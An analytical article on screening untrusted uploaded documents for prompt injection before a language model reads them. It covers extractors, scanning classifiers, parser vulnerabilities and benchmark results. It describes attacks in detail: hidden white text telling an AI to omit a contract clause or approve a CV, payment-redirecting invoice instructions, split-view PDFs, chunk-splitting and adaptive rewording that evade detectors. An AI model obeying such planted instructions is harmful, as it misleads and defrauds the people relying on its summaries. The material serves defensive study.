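# Extract-then-scan defences for untrusted documents: what text-only screening catches and what the extraction step leaves exposed

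## What is an extract-then-scan design?

An extract-then-scan design screens uploaded files before a language model works on them. One program, the extractor, parses the file's bytes and returns plain text. Another, the scanning core, checks that text for planted instructions and returns a verdict, without ever opening the file itself. The application also records where the file came from, and uses that record and the verdict to decide whether to give the model the document.

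An untrusted document is a file whose content may come from someone who wants to mislead or attack the system that reads it. The documents considered here are contracts, invoices, CVs, court filings and manuscripts that one party writes and another party's software reads. Most untrusted documents are harmless. The term describes how little the recipient knows about the author, so it covers contracts from honest suppliers as well as dishonest ones.

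### Indirect prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of any attached document as one continuous text. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an attacker with no access to the conversation could leave text where a model would later read it, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat and other systems.

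In the simplest case, a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives this example and explains why the fix for a similar weakness in databases doesn't work for language models. Text typed into a web form could once run as a database command. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separate channel, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it.

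Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping the text a chat model receives in tags that identify each stretch as the system's, the user's, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output, and they train the model to give tool output no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how well the tags work. Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in each tag in turn, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside a user tag, so its style overrode the user tag. These figures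 come from one conversation and one open model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report similar results in others. Confusion of this sort also predicted harm. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

Even so, current models resist most attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers seldom can, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

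Newer models are still more vulnerable to instructions in documents than to direct attacks from users. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, against an average of 3.77% when the instructions sat in outside content. Claude Opus 5 has the best recent result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on its browser agent in 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The percentages from these tests are not comparable with one another, since the attacks and the number of tries differ. Gray Swan, which hosted the competition, has kept rerunning it, most recently in August 2026, and has since added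 a three-week bug bounty, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A 2% failure rate may be tolerable for a single upload, but it is harder to accept for a company that takes in thousands of files from strangers, so such a company has reason to check documents before the model gets them.

### One contract through the pipeline

Suppose a purchasing department receives a one-page supplier contract as a PDF. The contract sets out prices, delivery dates and a clause that lets the supplier raise its prices every January. A sentence below the signature line, in white type on the white page, instructs any AI system that reads the file to leave the price-increase clause out of its summary. A buyer sees only blank space there, uploads the file and asks an assistant for the main terms.

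People have already hidden instructions to AI in real documents. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers 84,250 reais over a white-on-white sentence addressed to AI, according to Lrytas' *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026), a Lithuanian news report. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, describes a Connecticut claimant who lost his electronic filing privileges for hiding white text in his filings that told any AI reviewer to agree with him. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports on an invoice email with a hidden block telling the summarising AI to add a fake priority action that changed a vendor's payment details.

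The application first receives the contract as bytes. Some systems run lightweight checks at this point. *Countermind* (2025), a research design, compares a file's first few bytes with the type its name indicates, so a file named as a PDF must have the structure of one.

The extractor then opens the file. A PDF contains characters, called its text layer, and instructions for drawing them in a given font, place and colour. A viewer follows those instructions to produce the rendered page that a person sees. A plain-text extractor keeps the characters and drops the colour, so the contract's white sentence comes out in the same form as the others. Anyone can reproduce this by copying the whole document into a plain-text editor, a check that Infor.pl's *Pułapki w AI* recommends. Extraction exposes the sentence but discards its white colour, the best evidence against it. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha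 and Subramanian, 2026) points out that the suspicious thing about such a sentence is often how it reached the model, which plain text no longer records.

Next, the scanning core receives the string. It may consist of rules that match known phrases, a small classifier trained on past attacks, or another language model with its own prompt. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes a scanner of the third kind, which reads raw document text before the main assistant does. It returns whether it found an injection, the exact suspicious passage and a confidence score. Its prompt exempts ordinary prose and legal text unless they clearly try to direct the assistant, and it leans towards not flagging when in doubt. The exemption matters for documents such as contracts, where nearly every line tells someone what to do and the scanner has to pick out the instruction aimed at the assistant.

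The application also attaches a provenance label, which records where the content came from. The contract came from outside the company, so it is labelled high-untrust, meaning that anyone could have written it and it needs the strictest handling. The label is based on the document's origin, so a clean scan does not change it. According to the documentation for Parsewall, a small open-source scanner, even the tool's lowest risk rating does not make a document trusted, and the text it passes on carries a marker identifying the content as untrusted data.

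Next, a policy determines what happens to the file, usually blocking it, sending it to a person for review or letting it pass. If the white sentence gets a high score, the contract is blocked. If the score is middling, the contract goes to an employee, who can look for text that isn't visible on the page. The policy also needs a rule for files that the extractor cannot read. Superagent's *Files*, the documentation of a commercial scanner, lists images, encrypted PDFs and PDFs that need OCR (optical character recognition, which reads text from an image of the page) as "unscannable instead of safe".

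If the contract passes, it goes to the consumer, which is the model that reads the document using its own file handling. The consumer may not receive the same text that the scanner checked. The code accompanying Superagent's *Scan file uploads for prompt injections* scans the extracted text and, if the verdict is clean, sends the original PDF to a Gemini model. Two different pieces of software therefore open the same file, and the code does not compare their results.

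It is hard to predict what the consumer will do with a hidden sentence, and the sentence need not look like an attack. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five printed questions, an optional challenge and another problem that existed only in the extractable text. Both solved the hidden problem correctly along with the rest, although both had noticed something odd about the document.

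Extract-then-scan systems parse a document first and then judge the extracted text. Separating the two steps also keeps risky file-handling code away from the component that makes the security decision. The term describes a pattern rather than a standard, and the systems that fit it differ considerably. *Countermind* runs OCR on images inside the document and joins everything into a single text for its security check. NeuralTrust's *Document analyzer* also runs OCR where needed, then checks the extracted text with the same detectors it uses on the user's prompt. Parsewall goes beyond a strictly text-only scan by also rendering the page and comparing the OCR output with the embedded text.

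### Three kinds of failure

A scanner can misclassify text that the extractor has returned correctly. The white sentence may be extracted intact, only for the scanner to classify it as another contract term. Phrase lists are especially prone to this error because, as David C warns, there are endless ways to reword a command to get past a filter. A scanner can also block a harmless contract because one of its clauses forbids the buyer to process the document with AI.

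A scanner can also fail because it checks the wrong text. An extraction gap is a reproducible difference between the rendered page and the text an extractor returns. The white sentence is a simple example, and a fairly benign one for the defender, because the extractor returns text that readers can't see on the page and the scanner can check it. The gap is more dangerous when a contract carries its instruction inside a picture. An extractor without OCR returns nothing from the picture, so the scanner approves the remaining text and a consumer that can read images receives the instruction unchecked. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) studies split-view PDFs, which are built so that people and extractors receive different content. The strings planted in its tests were ordinary claims and contained no commands. A contract built this way could show one price on the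 page and have another in the extracted text, and a scanner looking for instructions would correctly find none.

The file can also attack the extractor. The extractor processes bytes that a stranger chose, and a malformed file may crash it, exhaust its memory or, at worst, make it run the attacker's code. A contract that attacks the extractor needs no planted sentence, so its text may be harmless. DocFirewall's *LLM-aware document intake security scanning for PDF/DOCX/PPTX/XLSX* lists zip bombs, small archives that expand to an enormous size, among the threats to stop before a document reaches the parser. The usual protection is a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach if an attacker takes it over.

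The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure need largely different fixes. A better classifier can't catch text that the extractor never passes to it. Sandboxing the extractor doesn't change the text it extracts, so the scanner may still miss the white sentence.

### Recall and false-positive rate

Two numbers describe a scanner's performance. Recall is the share of malicious documents that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags. Suppose ten contracts arrive, four with a planted instruction and six without, and the scanner flags three of the four and two of the six. Its recall is 3/4, or 75%, and its false-positive rate is 2/6, or about 33%. Neither number can be calculated from the other, because they are shares of different groups. Both are needed, since a scanner that flags all ten contracts has 100% recall but is useless because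 it also flags every harmless one. Most scanners produce a score and flag a document when the score crosses a set threshold. Loosening the threshold generally raises both recall and the false-positive rate.

Real tests work the same way with more files. On 2,919 synthetic single-page PDFs, Thienpreecha and Subramanian's main detector caught 971 of the 973 injected files (99.8% recall) and wrongly flagged 78 of the other 1,946 (a 4.0% false-positive rate). The detector used the structure of each PDF as well as its text, which gave it an advantage over a text-only scan.

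Even a false-positive rate of 4% can overwhelm reviewers when attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 contracts, of which ten carry an injection. The detector would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 400 harmless contracts, so about 39 of every 40 flagged contracts would contain no injection.

A high recall figure may also fail to reflect extraction gaps that hide text from the scanner. Thienpreecha and Subramanian included an injected file in their benchmark only after confirming that extraction from the raw PDF returned the planted text, which excluded files whose instructions an extractor would have missed.

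## Why keep file parsing out of the scanning core?

The main reason to keep file parsing out of the scanning core is security. File formats are large, the software that parses them often has memory errors, and an attacker may be able to take over a scanner through a file it opens. The split is also practical, because text classifiers accept only strings, and a component that takes a string and returns a verdict is easier to test and reuse. The security benefit depends on the extractor running with fewer privileges than the core, which the split makes possible but doesn't guarantee.

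### Complex formats and unsafe parsers

A parser turns a sequence of bytes into something structured, such as pages, fonts and characters. It uses values from the file to decide what to do next, so whoever made the file has some influence over what the parser does. *The Rule Of 2*, a security guideline for Chromium developers, warns that parsing is hard to do safely and that each decision based on the input's bytes adds risk. Large formats require many such decisions. A PDF can include encryption, compression and embedded fonts, and a RAR archive can carry small programs for the unpacking software to run.

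The risk also depends on the language the parser is written in. In C and C++, the programmer has to make sure that every read and write stays inside the right area of memory. If a file contains more data than the program has set aside space for, and the program doesn't check, the extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. This error, called a buffer overflow, can crash the program or let an attacker take it over. Languages such as Python, Java and Rust prevent most errors of this kind.

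Chromium cites an estimate by Matt Miller of Microsoft that about 70% of the vulnerabilities fixed in security updates each year are memory-safety issues. In Chromium's records, as of March 2019, only about 5 of 130 public critical bugs had some other obvious cause. Both figures are several years old and neither comes from document extractors, so they show how common these errors are in large programs, not in PDF libraries.

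An extractor written in a memory-safe language avoids much of the problem, but the libraries it calls may do the parsing in an unsafe one. Chromium's guideline doesn't count Android's BitmapFactory image decoder as memory-safe, because its Java code only passes the image to C++ code. A Python PDF library that relies on a C library has the same weakness.

### Antivirus scanners as targets

Antivirus software has the longest record of this problem because it opens incoming files automatically, often before any person does. In *Sophail*, a 2012 analysis of Sophos Antivirus, Ormandy argued that such products "introduce a vast attack surface to a hostile environment" by design. He combined flaws in the software into an attack that took full control of a machine without its user doing anything. Sophos also licensed its scanning engine to makers of routers and other network devices, so the flaws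 reached customers who had never bought Sophos antivirus software.

CERT Coordination Center's *Sophos Antivirus contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2012) lists eight problems from Ormandy's report. Four were in code that parsed PDFs, two archive formats and Visual Basic programs. In the PDF case, the scanner copied an encryption key from the file into a five-byte space, although the file could declare a longer key. Sophos released patches. The other four problems were unrelated to parsing, so moving the parsers out of the scanning core would not have fixed them. One was an update service that loaded code from a folder any user could write to.

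A more recent example is CVE-2025-20260, a buffer overflow in the PDF parser of ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine. The flaw could crash the scanner or let an attacker run code, and ClamAV (2025) announced a fix in June 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-20260* (2025) gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10. That score overstates the danger for many installations, because the flaw affected only scanners configured with a maximum file size of at least 1,024 MB and a maximum scan size of at least 1,025 MB. In a description reproduced by FreeBSD, Cisco considered a crash the likely result and called code execution possible "although unproven".

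The faulty code was older than version 1.0.0, but nobody could trigger the error until that version allowed larger memory allocations based on untrusted data. A change to one part of a parser can therefore make an old, harmless mistake exploitable. The releases that fixed this flaw also fixed an error in ClamAV's copy of a decompression library, where the program could keep using memory it had already released. The library's developers had fixed this in their version 18.03, but ClamAV maintains a modified copy and adds selected fixes to it instead of upgrading. Anyone who builds a parser into a scanner takes on this kind of maintenance for every format the scanner opens.

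These cases involve malware scanners, so they apply to prompt-injection scanners only by analogy. The analogy is close because both kinds of software automatically open files from strangers. A prompt-injection scanner also controls what the model may read, so an attacker who took it over could approve any document.

### The Rule of 2

Chromium's guideline turns this experience into a simple test. Code should combine no more than two of the following:

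- untrustworthy inputs
- an unsafe implementation language
- high privilege

Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019. Privilege here means what a program can access. A process has high privilege if it can do anything its user can do, with all of that user's data and accounts.

Suppose the purchasing department's application scans the supplier contract by calling a PDF library written in C, inside the same process that holds its database password. This breaks the rule because the contract comes from a stranger, C is unsafe and the process has access to valuable data. The developers could fix this by using a parser written in a safe language or by moving the parser into a sandbox. Chromium also permits the combination when the input is cryptographically proven to come from a trusted business, but an upload labelled high-untrust has no such proof.

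Extract-then-scan usually relies on the sandbox. A low-privilege extractor handles the dangerous bytes, and the core receives only text. Chromium describes a similar technique for images, called normalisation. A low-privilege process converts a PNG file into raw pixels plus a few facts about their size and layout, and passes these to a more privileged process. Even if a malicious PNG compromises the first process, the second only has to read a simple structure.

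Plain text serves the same purpose here as the pixels, but it is slightly more complex to handle. Chromium lists converting bytes into Unicode characters among its error-prone tasks, and the core still needs code to divide the text into tokens or search it for patterns. The guideline makes an exception for RE2, a pattern-matching library that developers have tested against hostile input for years. It also warns that matching a pattern doesn't make a string safe, and passing through an extractor doesn't make text safe either.

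Chromium doesn't fully comply with its own rule. Its networking process on Windows is written in C++, handles untrustworthy data and does not run in a sandbox by default. The developers prioritise avoiding new violations while they reduce the existing ones. A company that already has a parser inside its scanner could realistically do the same.

### Recognising input before processing it

Language-theoretic security (LangSec) offers a more theoretical argument for the split. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (December 2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues proposed treating a program's valid inputs as a formal language, with an exact grammar like that of a programming language. The input-handling code is then a recogniser, which accepts strings that fit the grammar and rejects the rest. In *From “shotgun parsers” to more secure stacks* (2013), Bratus, Patterson and Hirsch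 criticised programs that scatter these checks through the code that acts on the input. They called such a program a "shotgun parser", because it may already be working on part of an input when it finds that another part is invalid.

If a grammar is simple enough, a small program can fully check whether an input follows it. In more powerful grammars, validity can become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine it correctly for every input. Developers can then test extensively and still miss inputs that break their assumptions. Sassaman and colleagues therefore advise making an input language no more powerful than its task requires.

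The core of an extract-then-scan system follows this advice well, because its input is a string up to some maximum length, which is easy to check. The extractor still has to deal with the full complexity of PDF, and it may not be a recogniser in the strict sense, since many extractors try to recover text from damaged files instead of rejecting them. Sassaman and colleagues criticise this sort of leniency because each program repairs bad input in its own way, so different programs read the same input differently. A strict extractor would be safer, but it would also reject contracts from honest suppliers whose software writes slightly faulty PDFs.

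Their other main principle is less favourable to extract-then-scan. When components exchange data as bytes, the security of the whole system depends on their interpreting those bytes the same way. In one example, a website certificate contained several names. One program returned only the first, another accepted the certificate for two banks and a third accepted it for any site. In another example, attackers evaded network monitors by sending traffic that the monitors reassembled differently from the computers they protected. For sufficiently complex formats, no general method can prove that two parsers agree. An extract-then-scan system has this problem whenever the consumer opens the original file, so adding an extractor can make the system less consistent even though it protects the core.

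LangSec also doesn't help much in deciding whether the extracted text is malicious. To stop SQL injection, Sassaman and colleagues recommend defining a small, safe subset of the database language and rejecting everything else. But contracts are written in ordinary prose, and nobody has a grammar that accepts every legitimate clause and rejects every instruction aimed at an AI system. The theory supports keeping complex file formats out of the core, but the core still has to classify text by its meaning.

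### Classifiers that accept only strings

Prompt Shields, a detection service from Microsoft, has a string-only interface. A request contains the user's prompt and a list of documents, each a string. The service returns true or false for each document to indicate whether it detected an attack. The request has no field for a PDF, so the caller has to extract the text first.

The caller may also have to divide the text. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives a limit of five documents totalling 10,000 characters. That page describes an earlier preview, but TrueFoundry, whose software connects applications to the service, gives the same 10,000-character limit per request, which is roughly three or four pages of a contract. If the caller cuts a longer contract in the middle of a planted instruction, no single request contains the whole instruction.

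Classifiers need strings, so something has to extract the text, but that doesn't settle which component should do it. Google's Model Armor, which screens language models' inputs and outputs, does its own extraction for PDFs, Word documents, PowerPoint slides and Excel sheets before scanning their text, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. It can also screen separate image files, but not images embedded in documents. As more services become able to screen images directly, the need for strings will become a weaker reason to design the whole system around text.

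### Testing and reuse

A string interface makes the core easier to test. A developer can write each test as a piece of text and an expected verdict, then run thousands of them without creating any PDFs. If the core wrongly blocks a contract, an auditor can repeat the decision from the saved string. The narrow interface also suits fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs to find crashes. Chromium makes a similar argument for its own message format and calls it a big improvement to confine possible bugs to a small area that developers can fuzz well.

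The same core can also check emails, web pages and contracts. Supporting a new file type requires a new extractor but no change to the core. The drawback is that the core can't use clues specific to one file type, as with the white sentence.

Testing the core on strings also does not test extraction. Palo Alto Networks' *Scan Modalities*, the documentation for a service that simulates attacks on AI systems, describes file uploads as an attack surface "that text-only scans cannot reach". The service therefore places adversarial instructions in the text layer of real documents and uploads them to the system under test. A team with a well-tested core still needs to test the whole pipeline this way, so the split saves less testing than it may appear to.

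### Where existing products parse the file

Products differ in how much parsing they leave to the customer, and Superagent's text-only guard leaves all of it. The guide tells developers to extract PDF text with a library such as pdf-parse, but the quick-start code decodes the file's raw bytes as text, and the accompanying example runs that code on a PDF. PDFs usually store page text in compressed form, so much of the supplier contract would reach the scanner as gibberish, probably including the white sentence. The scanner could easily find nothing wrong, and the example would then send the original PDF to the model. A comment in the code mentions the need for a PDF library, but a developer who copies the example and sees "File passed security check" has little reason to suspect a problem.

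Superagent does the extraction itself in its separate file-scoring service. The customer provides a web address, and the service downloads the file, checks that its type is consistent, extracts a limited amount of text and checks that text with fixed rules and then a language model. It limits downloads to 25 MB and treats Office documents and archives as unscannable. Because Superagent chooses the extractor, it can handle failures the same way for every customer. But the service accepts only public addresses, so the purchasing department would have to put its confidential contract on the open web to use it.

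Whether Model Armor scans files or only text depends on how the customer connects to it. Google Cloud's *Overview* of its integrations states that the direct programming interface accepts text, documents and images. Among the integrations with other Google services, only Gemini Enterprise supports documents, and the rest scan only text. A company could therefore use Model Armor in two applications and have file screening in only one. Through the direct interface, Model Armor only reports what it finds, and the customer's application has to do the blocking.

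Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list a 10,000-token limit for the prompt-injection filter, or about 40,000 characters by Google's rule of thumb. If a longer text produces no match, the service reports that it skipped detection. An application that treats this result as clean would let long contracts through without a complete check.

Parsewall puts the most emphasis on isolation. One process accepts uploads and returns results, while a separate worker opens the files. The worker has no network access, cannot write to its main file system and has fixed limits on processor time, memory and temporary storage. It returns a risk level, the evidence and its location, and any structural anomalies in a fixed format. If a file is corrupt, encrypted or unsupported, the scan fails closed, so the tool doesn't report the file as low-risk.

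This protects the application from the parser, but the worker both parses the file and assesses its risk. A file that took over the worker could therefore forge a low-risk result, which a separate scanning core should make harder. The protection also depends on how Parsewall is installed. The documentation describes the isolated worker as part of the Docker version, whereas the GitHub Action installs Parsewall directly in the environment that runs the workflow.

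### Who is responsible for the extractor?

The main objection to separating parsing from scanning is that it moves the risk to a component that the core's developers neither choose nor test. A vendor can truthfully say that its core never opens a hostile file, while its customers open those files with old PDF libraries on machines that hold confidential data. The vendor probably knows more about the danger than its customers do. Superagent's quick start shows how easily extraction can go wrong, even in a security company's own example and without a parser exploit.

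Supporters of the split can reply that a separate extractor is easier to isolate and replace. When researchers find a flaw like the one in ClamAV's PDF parser, the operator can update or replace the extractor without changing the core. The extractor can also run with no network access and no passwords, because it needs neither to turn a file into text.

The reply is sound when the extractor runs as a separate process with fewer privileges. Some applications instead call the extractor as a library in the same process as the core. A memory error in the extractor can then corrupt the core's memory, so separating the two in the source code provides almost no protection against a hostile file.

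Even when the extractor is properly isolated, an attacker who controls it can make it return the text of a harmless contract, which the core will approve. Chromium tells developers to validate whatever comes back from a sandboxed process, but the core can only check that the text is well formed and of a reasonable length. It can't verify that the text came from the file. An operator who replaces the extractor also needs to measure the scanner's error rates again, because the new extractor may order or join the text differently.

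Somebody does have to take responsibility for extraction, and a string interface makes it easy for a vendor to leave that to customers who are less able to do it. But the split doesn't require this, because a vendor could supply a default extractor in its own sandbox and still let customers with a better one send text directly to the core.

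## How much does a scanner catch when it sees only text?

Text-only scanners miss many planted instructions, even when the extractor has returned every word correctly. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, caught about a quarter of the injected files in one PDF benchmark and 5% of the manipulated résumés in a sample of real job applications. The second figure is low partly because most manipulated résumés contain hidden keywords and no instructions for PromptGuard to detect. Text scanners do even worse when attackers can test different wordings on them first.

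### Rules, classifiers and judges

A rule list is fast, and an auditor can see which rule matched. But rewording the text defeats it, and a rule broad enough to match every request to omit something would also match ordinary confidentiality clauses.

A small trained classifier learns from examples instead. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes PromptGuard and several similar detectors as versions of BERT, a language model far smaller than those behind chatbots. Their developers trained them on harmless prompts and known attacks. A classifier can recognise wording that isn't on any list, but usually only if the wording resembles attacks in its training data.

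PromptArmor uses a larger language model as a judge. It can consider who a sentence is addressed to, so it has a better chance of telling a clause that binds the buyer from a sentence aimed at the buyer's AI assistant. But the judge also has to read the hostile text, and may follow its instructions. DataSentinel, another detector, uses this weakness as a test. It instructs a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the document, and flags the document if the model doesn't repeat the key.

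Judges also take longer. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports average times per résumé of 0.03 seconds for PromptGuard, 0.79 for PromptArmor and 1.14 for DataSentinel. At those speeds, 10,000 résumés would take PromptGuard five minutes and PromptArmor a little over two hours.

Legal documents are full of orders, which makes them difficult for all of these methods. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) describes DEFlagra, a free detector for Brazilian legal text. Its maker, InteliLaw, designed it to distinguish procedural orders, such as an order to summon a party, from orders addressed to a machine.

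### Long documents and split instructions

DEFlagra accepts at most 10,000 characters per analysis, the same limit as Microsoft's Prompt Shields, so a 30,000-character contract must be split into at least three pieces. If a cut splits the planted sentence, one piece may end with a reference to any AI system reading the contract, and the next may begin with a request to omit a clause. Either half could pass as contract language on its own.

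The usual remedy is to let the pieces overlap. If each 10,000-character piece repeats the last 1,000 characters of the one before, any passage of up to 1,000 characters appears whole in at least one piece. The contract then needs four pieces instead of three. Overlap doesn't help if the attacker spreads the instruction across the document, with a definition on one page and a sentence that relies on it several pages later. The scanner gets only harmless fragments, which a consumer that reads the whole contract can put together.

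Splitting a document also increases false alarms. Suppose a scanner wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and the application blocks a document if any piece is flagged. If the errors are independent, a harmless document of 20 pieces has about an 18% chance of being blocked (1 − 0.99²⁰). A scanner's published false-positive rate for short texts can therefore be much lower than its rate for long contracts.

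Sending the whole document avoids splitting it but makes a short instruction harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues give this as one reason general-purpose detectors did badly on résumés, where the injected passage is a small part of the text. Their detector first finds text that a person couldn't see, then passes only those excerpts to a judge. This solves the length problem, but it needs the text's colour, size and position, which a text-only scanner doesn't have.

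### The CrackedPDFs benchmark

Length hardly matters in CrackedPDFs because every document has one page. Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated 4,983 base documents from 14 templates, including invoices, memos, forms and course handouts. From these they produced 29,322 PDFs, of which 9,774 carried a hidden instruction. The other 19,548 were harmless and included matched controls, which are variants of the same base documents. The controls make it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising the template or side effects of the file-generation process.

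Thienpreecha and Subramanian used 23,766 files for training, 2,637 for validation and 2,919 for testing. They kept all variants of a base document in the same set, so no detector trained on a variant of a test document.

They report most results as F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged files that are really malicious:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The main detector, a hybrid that uses both structure and text, had a recall of 0.998. It made 971 correct flags and raised 78 false alarms, so its precision was 971/1,049, or 0.926, and its F1 was 0.960.

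| Detector | F1 on the 2,919 test files |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, given extracted text | 0.390 |
| Flagging every file (calculated for comparison) | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on structure only | 0.502 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost on structure only | 0.651 |
| Hybrid of structure and text | 0.960 |
| TF-IDF on text only | 1.000 (discounted) |

PromptGuard's recall was 0.252, which means that it caught about 245 of the 973 injected files and missed about 728. Its F1 of 0.390 is lower than that of a scanner that flags everything, but this comparison understates how reliable its warnings were. Its recall and F1 together imply a precision of about 0.86, so it raised only around 40 false alarms. Its clean verdicts were of little use, because about 28% of the files it passed were injected, compared with a third of all the test files.

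TF-IDF is a much simpler method. It gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a document and the fewer other documents contain it, and a classifier then learns which words go with injected files. The classifier made no mistakes on the test set. But the benchmark's software had wrapped every planted instruction in a fixed marker, along with an identifier for the sample, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian found that these markers and other artificial phrases were among the features the classifier relied on most. Because the classifier had partly learned to recognise the benchmark, and real attackers don't label their instructions this way, the perfect score is almost no evidence of how well the method would work on real contracts. Thienpreecha and Subramanian removed the known markers from the text they gave the hybrid detector.

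Practically all of the hybrid's 78 false alarms must have been on the matched controls. It classified 95.9% of the 973 injected files and their 973 controls correctly, which leaves about 80 errors, and only two of those were missed injections. Its false-positive rate was therefore about 8% on the controls and close to zero on the other harmless files. The overall rate of 4% depends on the mix of harmless files in the test, so a company whose suppliers send unusual but innocent PDFs could see more false alarms.

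Within each pair, the hybrid always gave the injected file the higher score. This was no longer always true when Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested it on types of attack that they had left out of training. One was the acrostic, which spells out a message in, for example, the first letters of successive lines. The hybrid ranked the injected file above its control in only 42.4% of acrostic pairs, whereas guessing would get about 50%. Even if an extractor returns every word of an acrostic, there may be no suspicious sentence for a scanner to find. With another type, which hides the message in tiny characters, the hybrid ranked every pair correctly but had a low F1 because the threshold didn't separate injected files from harmless ones.

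### Does extraction discard the decisive evidence?

The benchmark only partly supports Thienpreecha and Subramanian's argument that flattening a PDF into plain text discards the evidence that a sentence was hidden. At most, it shows that structure helps when combined with text. Detectors that used structure alone did poorly. Logistic regression scored 0.502 with the correct labels and 0.499 with randomly shuffled ones, so it had learned almost nothing useful. XGBoost, which can pick up more complex patterns, reached only 0.651. If the decisive evidence were in the structure, these detectors should have done much better.

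The gap between PromptGuard and the hybrid doesn't show how much structure helps either, because the hybrid was also trained on thousands of files from the same generator as the test set, while PromptGuard was a general-purpose classifier that had never seen the benchmark. A fairer comparison would train one detector on the cleaned text alone and another on the cleaned text plus structure. Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't report a score for the text-only version, and their TF-IDF result can't substitute for it because of the markers. Most of the hybrid's success may therefore have come from learning the benchmark's typical instructions, with structure adding little.

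Their conclusion is more cautious than the argument about flattening. They call the evidence "not purely structural and not universal", and they don't claim that the results apply to real-world PDFs, scanned documents or attackers who adapt. The benchmark is good evidence against relying on an off-the-shelf text classifier in an extract-then-scan system, but it doesn't show that a text-only classifier trained on the right documents would fail.

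### Attackers who adapt

CrackedPDFs is a fixed set of files, so nobody rewrote an instruction after a detector caught it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against attackers who did adapt. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

Four of the defences were detectors of the kind a scanning core might use. The attack success rate was above 90% against PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and a detector from Protect AI, and 71% against PIGuard. Combining several detectors didn't fix the problem. Many of the successful texts read like routine office instructions, and the detectors couldn't have flagged them without also flagging a lot more harmless text. The same problem would arise with contracts, where a planted request can look like another term.

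The attackers in the automated tests received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. A job applicant who sends one CV to one employer gets no such feedback, but PromptGuard is publicly available, so an applicant could practise on a private copy. The success rates also depend on the model behind the detector, since an attack had to evade the detector and then work on the model. Newer models resist injection better, so the same attacks would probably succeed less often against a current system, though the detector would be no harder to evade.

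Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. How useful they are therefore depends on how many real attacks are of this kind.

### Hidden text in real résumés

In the largest field study, Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment platform, some dating back to 2019. Their detector looked for text that a person couldn't see, then used a language model to assess whether that text was an attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

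More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained what Zhang and colleagues call data injection, such as invisible lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Only 9.5% of those in the more recent dataset and 4.3% of those in the longer-running one contained an instruction. That is about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400. All of the instructions were in readable language, without the unnatural wording that automated attack methods tend to produce, and about 60% combined several well-known techniques.

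Zhang and colleagues then ran the three text detectors on 10,000 of the résumés, of which 100 were manipulated:

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.050 | 0.455 |
| PromptArmor | 0.070 | 0.583 |
| DataSentinel | 0.870 | 0.009 |

DataSentinel's high recall is useless in practice, because its precision implies that it flagged more than 9,000 of the 10,000 résumés. PromptGuard and PromptArmor each raised only five or six false alarms but missed more than 90 manipulated résumés. PromptArmor uses a larger model than PromptGuard but detected only two more.

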